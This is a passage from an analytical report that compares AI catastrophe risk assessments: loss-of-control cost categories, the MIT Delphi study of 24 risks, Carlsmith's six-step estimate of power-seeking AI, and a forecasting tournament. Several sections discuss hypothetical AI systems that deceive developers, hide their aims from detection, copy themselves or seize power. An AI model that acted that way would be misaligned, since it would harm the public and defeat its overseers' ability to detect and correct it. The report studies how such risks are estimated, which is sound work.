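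The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is a cost of $1.4 billion. A 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The assessment's threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was lower, at $100 million. An AI cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would easily pass the infrastructure threshold, but Stix and colleagues would class it as a deviation if they went by cost alone.

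Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control should exclude deviations, partly because none of the 12 scenarios falls below the boundary. That is decent evidence of how researchers use the term, but poor evidence that small failures are a different kind of event, since people who write about future AI disasters have little reason to describe minor ones. The sample also favours extinction because, as Stix and colleagues note, its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

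The middle category runs from $1.4 billion to about $550 trillion, so the worst bounded event could cost almost 400,000 times as much as the mildest. Stix and colleagues don't intend any of the boundaries to be exact, and they expect further research to divide this category. Until then, a government can't use the categories to choose among several bounded scenarios.

Leaving out likelihood has an advantage, though. Two people who disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance of an AI-caused pandemic can still agree that it would be bounded and plan how to contain one. But they can't use its category to decide whether it deserves more money than a more likely blackout.

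Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the chance of any specific scenario, but they consider it "highly unlikely" that society would never face a threat of loss of control once AI systems have enough access and ability to cause one. The claim has no end date, so a government can't use it to decide whether to prepare for this decade or the next century.

### Detection and agreement

These schemes would lead people to write down very different things about the deceptive model from the start of the report.

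| | Kilian and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people grade | A condition of the future, such as hidden misalignment remaining unsolved | A path from the model's features to a harm | The outcome if the model causes harm |
| Likelihood | One of five options | A band, with evidence and assumptions | None for individual scenarios |
| Impact | Effect on society and security | A severity band | Cost in dollars |
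| Difficulty of detection | In the wording of some conditions | Among the hazards to consider | Not graded |

The survey handles detection worst, because it mixes detection with other questions. *Definitions for Conditions*, which explains the options, includes one condition that combines AI systems that have learned the wrong goal with failures that are "impossible to detect". Someone who thinks such systems are likely but expects developers to usually catch them has no good answer. A low score could mean that the respondent expects either few hidden failures or good detectors.

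Wisakanto and colleagues list strategic deception, in which a system learns to hide its abilities or intentions, among the hazards inside a model. Their bands are for likelihood and severity, so an assessor can account for poor detection by raising one or both. This avoids counting the same monitoring twice, but a reader has to consult the written reasons to see how much detection affected the ratings.

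Persistence is different from detectability. A deceptive model may be very hard to notice but easy to switch off once somebody does, and a self-copying program may take years to remove even if it is obvious from the first day. Stix and colleagues raise the problem of detection when they call loss of control a "creeping problem" whose starting point may be hard to identify. This also makes their categories hard to apply during an event, because nobody yet knows its full consequences. An incident that first looks like a deviation may become a bounded loss of control within days.

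There is little evidence on whether people using these schemes would agree with one another. Kilian and colleagues come closest to testing this. They found that respondents with only basic knowledge of AI safety rated the conditions "somewhat haphazardly", while those with more knowledge gave more similar scores. They think experience leads to more moderate judgements, but shared reading could also explain the agreement, and nobody answered the survey twice.

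Stix and colleagues placed the 12 scenarios on the graph themselves. They used existing cost estimates for half of them and made their own rough calculations for the other half. Most scenarios have error bars, which show how much the available cost estimates vary, not how much independent raters would disagree. Another team could repeat the exercise fairly easily with the same 40 scenarios, and might well disagree about which 12 were concrete enough to include.

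Wisakanto and colleagues point to their method's record in nuclear power, aerospace and chemical processing. That record is a good reason to try it on AI, but it can't show that two teams would put the same AI risk in the same band. Researchers could test this as they did with the hospital teams that analysed antibiotics, by giving two teams the same model, test results and blank workbook. If the members of each team first made their estimates alone, as experts do in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), discussion wouldn't hide their disagreements.

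### Whether structure makes guesses look better than they are

A sceptic could object that this structure makes guesses look like science. A researcher's estimate of "somewhere between 1% and 10%" sounds like speculation in casual conversation, but like a finding on a report card that uses a method from the nuclear industry. A regulator is likely to trust the report card more, even if the researcher knows no more than before.

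Wisakanto and colleagues have a reasonable answer. They use wide bands because they agree that the probabilities can't be estimated precisely. They concede that no current method can guarantee safety and want decision-makers to consider the report card alongside the written reasons and other evidence. They also argue that existing assessments already depend on unwritten assumptions that outsiders can't check.

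This argument strongly supports writing down the assumptions, but it supports the report card less, because a busy official will read the card and skip the workbook. The card also presents estimates for many risks in the same format, so a well-tested estimate of data leaks may appear beside a guess about the collapse of the banking system.

The bands don't entirely solve the problem either. An assessor who chooses a band of 0.1% to 1% is claiming that the chance is neither 2% nor 0.05%, which can still be false precision for a threat nobody has seen. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI developers' safety policies for reducing complicated risks to coarse categories. Their own bands do this to some extent too, but they have an important advantage because a numerical band can turn out to be wrong. If an assessor puts a hundred different risks at 0.1% to 1% a year and ten of them happen in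 the first year, the assessor has made a serious mistake.

Catastrophes are too rare for an assessor to build a track record of estimating them. But an assessor who uses the same workbook for data leaks, fraud and other common failures will soon have a record on those. A bad record would be a strong reason to ignore the assessor's estimates of catastrophes, though a good one would not prove them right, since they depend on different evidence.

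## The MIT Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks for the period from late 2025 to late 2030. By comparison, Kilian and colleagues received 79 surveys on likelihood and set no fixed period. The experts in the 2026 study estimated how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm, rather than giving it a single score.

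### Three rounds of estimates

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This lets them learn from one another's arguments without deferring to whoever is most senior. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

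The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. Others joined through a public sign-up form and professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine at leading AI companies.

The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Someone who dismisses an AI with its own goals as science fiction is unlikely to claim expertise in it, so the panel for that risk probably leaves out some of the strongest sceptics.

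MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over the next five years. The experts divided 100 percentage points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm. They did this once for business as usual and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

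The experts did not score detectability. An expert who expected a threat to be hard to notice could reflect this only by giving more points to the worse levels. One expert seems to have done so, arguing that a catastrophe was "quite likely" because misaligned AI could go undetected during a critical period.

### What a distribution adds

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Someone who had to give this risk a single severity score would probably choose 2 or 3, which would leave out the 5% chance of catastrophe. The full distribution lets a hospital plan for the likely harm and a government plan for the worst.

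The researchers also summarise each distribution as an average severity, counting negligible as 1 and catastrophic as 5. The example averages 2.55. Like other averages of ordinal scores, this assumes the steps between levels are equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a severe loss of $1 billion, while another has an even chance of causing a substantial loss of $10 million or a catastrophic loss of $1 trillion. Both have an average severity of 4, but the second has an expected loss of about $500 billion, 500 times that of the first.

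Three risks in the study tie for the highest average severity, but the experts gave one of them a noticeably lower chance of catastrophe, which is why the distribution matters as well as the average.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
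| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether or not anyone wants them to. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to build AI and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

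Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, only five were above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Every risk still had at least a 5% chance.

The experts evidently thought mitigations would help, since average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The researchers kept the description of mitigations short to avoid tying people to a particular policy, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another an international treaty. An expert on overreliance noticed that the estimates for that risk had shifted by about five percentage points and wondered how much of the shift came from people's preference for round numbers.

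### How much the experts disagreed

The intervals in the table are narrower than the spread of the experts' answers. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the answers and seeing how much the average changes. The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% therefore shows how much the average might differ with another panel recruited in the same way. Individual experts' estimates and the true risk could both be far outside it.

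The width of the interval allows a rough estimate of how much the experts disagreed. About 120 experts said they knew about dangerous capabilities. If all of them rated the risk, the standard deviation (how far answers typically fall from the average) was about 27 percentage points. If fewer did, it was somewhat smaller. Since nobody can give a chance below zero, a spread that large around an average of 21.5% means that many experts gave much lower figures and a minority gave much higher ones.

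Readers could therefore mistake the average for a typical view. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the study's online charts, makes this mistake more likely by describing the figures as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". Experts spread their points across the levels instead of choosing one, so an average of 21.5% could arise even if every expert thought catastrophe was less likely than not.

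According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts disagreed most about how many points to give to catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as dangerous capabilities and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones. In the written comments on misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI systems would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a long attack on essential infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems to cause many smaller failures, and others doubted that current systems could have goals.

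The supplement describes changes between rounds through individual comments and doesn't give an average shift. One expert reconsidered the scores for competitive dynamics after reading other people's arguments, and decided that cutting corners on safety could cause quite severe harms. An expert on environmental harm kept their second-round estimate, and the expert on overreliance also declined to change theirs. The researchers picked these comments partly for their clarity, so readers can't tell from them how common it was to change an answer. But the data are public, so anyone could calculate the average change.

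The survey's design may have led experts to change their estimates less. It filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, so keeping an estimate took no effort. The supplement also labels its example of severity feedback as round three, while its vulnerability example covers rounds two and three, so experts may have had only one chance to revise their severity estimates after seeing everyone else's.

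Even a large shift towards agreement would be hard to interpret. Experts might converge because they came to understand a definition they had misread, which would improve the estimates, or because they felt uncomfortable being far from the average. For severity, the researchers sensibly reported the distributions and did not declare a consensus.

### What counts as catastrophic

The experts used a rubric that defines the five levels for ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment and democracy.

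| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Below $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
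| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion because of a late change to the survey. Catastrophic losses originally started at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey thought that was too low, partly because some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the severe band unchanged. They decided against a sixth level because it would make the survey harder to complete, but they could have extended the severe band to $100 billion instead. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss in the gap, and others may have rounded up or down without mentioning it.

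Whether to add up separate losses is a bigger problem. Several comments spread the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe over five years, which makes it $20 billion a year, and according to one of them, AI financial scams already exceed that. If this is right, a catastrophe from fraud is almost certain by 2030, because ordinary scams only have to continue. An expert who pictured a single $100 billion fraud would give a far lower probability. The question covers harm over five years, so adding up the scams is reasonable, but most people would picture something very different on hearing "catastrophe".

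It is also unclear how much of a loss to blame on AI. An expert on unequal performance asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the extra harm compared with doing the job without AI. For example, if a hospital's AI misses 50 tumours and its doctors would have missed 60, the AI has caused 50 failures by the first count and prevented ten by the second. In a comment on the study's announcement, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, not just AI. He suggested that if they barely changed, AI might not have increased the risks at all.

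Benefits cause a similar problem. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic. The expert added that this could happen even in a future where most people were flourishing.

The levels are also uneven across kinds of harm. A severe event starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, and a catastrophe starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, so one death would be equivalent to $1 million at the first threshold and $100,000 at the second. A leak of two million people's personal data counts as severe, the same level as an attack that kills half a million people. The instructions told experts to use the highest level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so an expert could rate a risk "severe" for its privacy harm alone.

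The researchers admit that the levels may not match, and say that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They left AI welfare, the possible suffering of AI systems, out of their main charts because none of the ten kinds of harm covered it. They had told experts to adapt the human rights column for it, which many found difficult. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that otherwise the suffering could be far worse than that of all factory farming, which is beyond the highest level on the rubric.

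The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore an average of estimates from experts who may have been thinking of a pandemic, a dictatorship or five years of cybercrime, not the chance that AI kills a million people. Press coverage can easily obscure this distinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports "a very real risk" of an international catastrophe and gives the financial threshold, but few readers would think of ordinary fraud as such a catastrophe.

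### The chance of at least one catastrophe

In the study, 18 risks each have an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe. If these risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Using the five published figures in the first table and 10% for the other 13 raises this to 91%.

The chance of at least one catastrophe would be much lower, at 21.5%, if the risks overlapped completely, meaning that the other risks caused catastrophes only when dangerous capabilities also did.

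The researchers warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The published figures can't show whether the joint probability is closer to 21.5% or to 91%, but treating the risks as independent probably gives too high a figure.

One reason is that a single event can belong to several categories. The researchers note that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The deceptive model from the start of the report could count under both dangerous capabilities and misalignment. If that model killed two million people, adding up the categories would count the same catastrophe twice.

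Some of the 24 risks are also causes of the others. Competitive dynamics, for example, kill people only indirectly, when a company in a hurry releases something dangerous, and that danger is probably on the list too. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. Another called risks from groups of AI agents more of a "catalyst" than a separate risk.

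Disagreement among experts also lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose half the experts give each of the 18 risks a 20% chance and the other half give them no chance. If the risks are independent, the first group would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 98% and the second at zero, for an average of 49%. Calculating from the average of 10% for each risk would instead give 85%, because it ignores the split between the two groups.

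The expected number of risks that cause a catastrophe is easier to calculate, because it doesn't depend on how the risks overlap. It is at least 18 × 0.1, or 1.8. If the risks are independent, one to three of them will probably cause a catastrophe by late 2030. If they overlap heavily, probably none will, but if one does, many others will too.

The estimates will be hard to check even after the five years are over, partly because what a period without a catastrophe would show depends on how much the risks overlap. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most about 9%, so such a period would be surprising. If they overlapped completely, the chance would be 78.5%, so it would be only weak evidence that the experts were wrong. The estimates also assume business as usual. If governments add new protections before 2030 and no catastrophe occurs, an expert can reasonably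 say that one would have happened without them.

### Beliefs and forecasts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The researchers chose specialists in AI risk because telling 24 technical risks apart takes expertise. They accept that forecasters with a record of accurate predictions might be better calibrated, and cite research in which subject experts often assigned much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes.

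The researchers nevertheless say that the estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a very weak test, because an estimate of 21.5% would pass it even if the forecasters said 3%, and those two numbers would lead to quite different policies. The forecasting question they cite also has different thresholds. It asks whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths, far fewer than the study's million, or a loss of $200 billion, twice the study's $100 billion.

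Forecasting tournaments are also hard to compare with the Delphi results. They produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but the researchers note that one tournament counted only catastrophes that killed at least 800 million people. A much lower chance of a much worse event is consistent with the Delphi results but doesn't support them.

The study's public summaries are more confident than the paper. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". A heading in the announcement from MIT Sloan, the university's business school, puts catastrophic AI risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The paper makes the same comparison but adds that 10% is only a reference level and that small changes to the rubric could move a risk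 across it. One of the frameworks it cites is for dam safety, and a limit for dam failures doesn't transfer easily to an average of beliefs about ten kinds of harm.

The case for acting may not depend on the comparison. Even if the experts' estimates are ten times too high, a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a million people within five years would justify a great deal of preventive work, and much more than a 2% chance that scams will continue to cost $20 billion a year. The rubric's mixing of such different harms therefore matters more for policy than whether the right figure is 15% or 25%.

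### What worried the experts most

At the end of the exercise, the researchers also ranked the risks a second way, by letting all 272 experts choose up to three of the 24 that most concerned them, whether or not they had claimed expertise in them. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of the experts, so even the top choice was only about twice as common as it would have been by chance.

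Three of these five are also among the five risks with the highest average severity. Competitive dynamics and false information are among the most severe risks but not among the top concerns. The most striking difference is for overreliance on AI, which ranks eighth for concern and 20th for severity.

The researchers suggest that people may worry more about vivid risks outside their own field, or about harms that the rubric doesn't fully cover. The second explanation fits overreliance well. One expert feared that people would gradually lose their judgement as they handed decisions to AI, and that this would be very hard to reverse. Loss of judgement isn't one of the rubric's ten kinds of harm, so an expert could only give it a high score based on the deaths, financial losses or damage to democracy it might cause.

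The experts also interpreted "concerning" differently. One chose loss of human agency partly because other people would probably neglect it. Another thought privacy breaches and data leaks were highly probable but left them out because they would probably become manageable soon. These are sensible ways to decide what to work on, but neither is a judgement of severity. The study didn't ask which risks would be easiest to reduce, so an organisation that wants to spend its money well would need more than either ranking.

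## Probabilities of AI catastrophe: Carlsmith's estimate and the forecasting tournament

The MIT panel's 21.5% covers outcomes as different as a pandemic and five years of online fraud. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance of a much narrower event, in which AI systems permanently take power from nearly everyone by 2070, without anyone intending it, and cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. This includes extinction, and could include survival under machines that nobody can control.

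### Six steps

Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the event into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones had happened, so multiplying the six gives the probability of the whole sequence. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future, to estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith published their median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

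| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build AI that beats the best people at powerful work, such as science or strategy, and that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. They have good reasons to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to make than versions that look worth using but would grab power | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
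| 4. Systems in use do grab power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Nearly everyone loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounds his 5.1% to 5%, and would add a point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six steps.

The deceptive model from the start of the report is one way step 3 could come true, because a dangerous system that hides its aims looks worth using. Carlsmith thinks this could happen, but only if the system has a particular set of incentives and developers fail to notice the deception, which he expects them to look for. His 40% therefore already includes a judgement about detectability that a reader can't separate from the rest of the estimate.

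The superforecasters thought the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. The largest relative gap is at step 5, where Carlsmith's estimate is eight times theirs. Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of everyone losing power, but he thinks a world where AI had caused that much damage would be in serious trouble. The largest gap in percentage points is at step 6, and it is partly about values, since the answer depends on whether a future run by AI could be good.

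In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the steps. The total could double without a large change to any of them. If the first five were 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, each 6 to 11 percentage points higher than before, the product would be 10%. Carlsmith reports that the total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the steps, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

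Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their opinions, and Carlsmith collected them in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The 12 reviewers whose estimates are public put the overall probability of catastrophe anywhere from below 0.001% to above 77%. Half gave 2% or less, and four gave 12% or more.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps makes moderate disagreements look very large. Two of the reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, never differed by more than a factor of five on any one step, but Kokotajlo was higher on all six. His figures multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, more than a hundredfold difference. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that they disagree most about step 3, which concerns how hard it is to make AI safe. Garfinkel gave it a 15% chance and Kokotajlo 75%, so they would gain more from debating that step than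 the total.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

Nate Soares, the reviewer who gave the highest figure, thinks the method is biased toward low estimates. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he shortened the argument to three steps and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He said this was probably still too low because he had not properly allowed for the "multi-stage fallacy", the tendency of a long chain of steps to produce a small number whatever the truth is.

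One way this could happen is that people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the reviews points out that if someone adds ten conditions that are almost sure to hold, but out of modesty gives each no more than 99%, their combined probability falls to about 90% for no good reason. At 90% each, it falls to 35%.

When estimating a later step, people may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose AI safety is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Judged separately, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 4.7%. But the chance that all six happen is 27%, because once the first few have happened, safety is probably hard and the rest become likely. The same error can occur in any risk model that multiplies inputs with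 a common cause.

Finally, a catastrophe might not need every step. Someone could build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and says the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover directly may respond to how vivid the story is and forget that it requires several separate failures. He also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, so the answer hardly changed. This is weak evidence, though, because he was trying to keep his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

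Soares also objects to dividing catastrophe, rather than survival, into stages. He thinks many things have to go right for people to survive. If survival required six things and each had an 80% chance given the others, the chance of survival would be 26% and the chance of disaster 74%. An 80% chance of success at each stage sounds more optimistic than a 40% chance of failure at a stage, yet it leads to a far higher risk.

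The superforecasters' medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole sequence was 1%, which at first looks like evidence of the bias. Carlsmith also reports that, in the same project, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those two estimates multiply to 2.4%, twelve times the 0.2% figure, although the later end date and the different definition explain some of the increase.

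Some of the gap between 0.2% and 1% may come from the use of medians. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps, and their answers are 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the three people's own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The product of the medians is therefore nine times too low, even though nobody in this example is biased.

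A better test would compare each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but his overall figure was 65%, which fits the objection. Most of the other reviewers' totals match their products closely, perhaps because they got the totals by multiplying. The bias is probably real, but nobody has measured its size, so we can't say whether 5% should be 6% or 50%. Anyone using a chain should also estimate the total directly, and publish both numbers if they differ.

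### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The reviewers mostly worked alone. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to learn whether people with opposing views would persuade one another. Of the 169 participants, Williams and the institute counted 89 as superforecasters and 80 as experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

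The participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

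The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 12% and 2%. These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because he included catastrophes that leave people alive and his estimate covered only the period to 2070.

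The medians also don't show how much people disagreed within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The second figure is 48 times the first, while the experts' median is only eight times the superforecasters'. Knowing that someone is an AI expert therefore helps fairly little in predicting their estimate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate did not materially change either side's views. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, calls it puzzling that people with an incentive to persuade each other did not converge after exchanging millions of words.

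The institute tried again in 2023 with smaller groups, as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes. Over eight weeks, it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

Carlsmith didn't change his estimate much either when the superforecasters disagreed with him. He found their written arguments unconvincing, and he doubted that accuracy on short-range questions is strong evidence of accuracy about 2070. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates. The blogger Scott Alexander also disagreed with the superforecasters. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, nearly 90 times their median, and asked in *The Extinction Tournament* whether he should lower it.

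The wording of the question could change estimates far more than the debate did. In a separate experiment, the institute's researchers asked members of the public about the risk of extinction in two ways. People who answered in percentages typically gave a few per cent. Those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", after seeing examples of very unlikely events typically gave less than one in a million, which is more than ten thousand times lower.

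One explanation is that people who mean "almost certainly not" type 1 or 2 because 1% feels like the smallest normal answer on a percentage scale. But the odds format doesn't necessarily reveal what they think, because a list of very rare events may pull answers down. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so their estimates might change less. Even so, a figure for extinction risk should come with the exact question and the answer format, because a tenfold difference between two surveys may come from the format rather than from differences between the respondents.

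### What the resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

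| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

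The experts did better here, but how much better depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the experts had given the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000, a ratio of 65. But faster progress in general would have made all four more likely together. In the extreme case, where the other three were certain to happen if AI reached gold-medal standard, the ratio is only 8.6% to 2.3%, or just under 4. The true ratio is probably somewhere between, so the results are moderate evidence that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better.

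They are much weaker evidence about extinction. A person can be right that AI will soon solve hard mathematics problems and wrong that it will then kill everyone. Climate experts also expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, and were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technology they study, and AI happened to be the field where they were right.

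Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The most accurate participants did not agree about the long-term risks, although the organisers had hoped they would. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero, so a good record on the 38 questions gives no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38% or 3%.

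More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, it would be another embarrassing miss for the superforecasters, but about AI progress rather than harm.

### Why nobody can check the calibration

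An unprecedented catastrophe has no record of outcomes to check forecasts against, and waiting for a few years helps very little.

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, p, of happening every year. The chance of n years without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A period without a catastrophe rules out a value of p, at 95% confidence, if such a period would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The limit is:

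p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AI chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, since late 2022. With n = 4, the limit is 1 − 0.473, or about 53%, so four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly chances that hardly anyone believes are that high. Lowering the limit to 1% would take ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298 years without a catastrophe.

Four years without a catastrophe would also do little to settle a realistic disagreement. Suppose someone starts out thinking that yearly chances of 1% and 0.1% are equally plausible. After those four years, the probability that the higher figure is right would have fallen from 50% to 49%.

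Even 298 years would be enough only if the chance stayed the same, and it won't. AI in 2022 is poor evidence about AI in 2060. The record is even worse for extinction, because no one would be left to record a year in which it happened.

Insurers avoid this problem by using a reference class, a set of many similar cases such as all the drivers in a city. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these closely resembles an AI catastrophe, and they give very different answers. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers a trend line through deaths that AI has already caused. He thinks it would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems and not the ones people are worried about.

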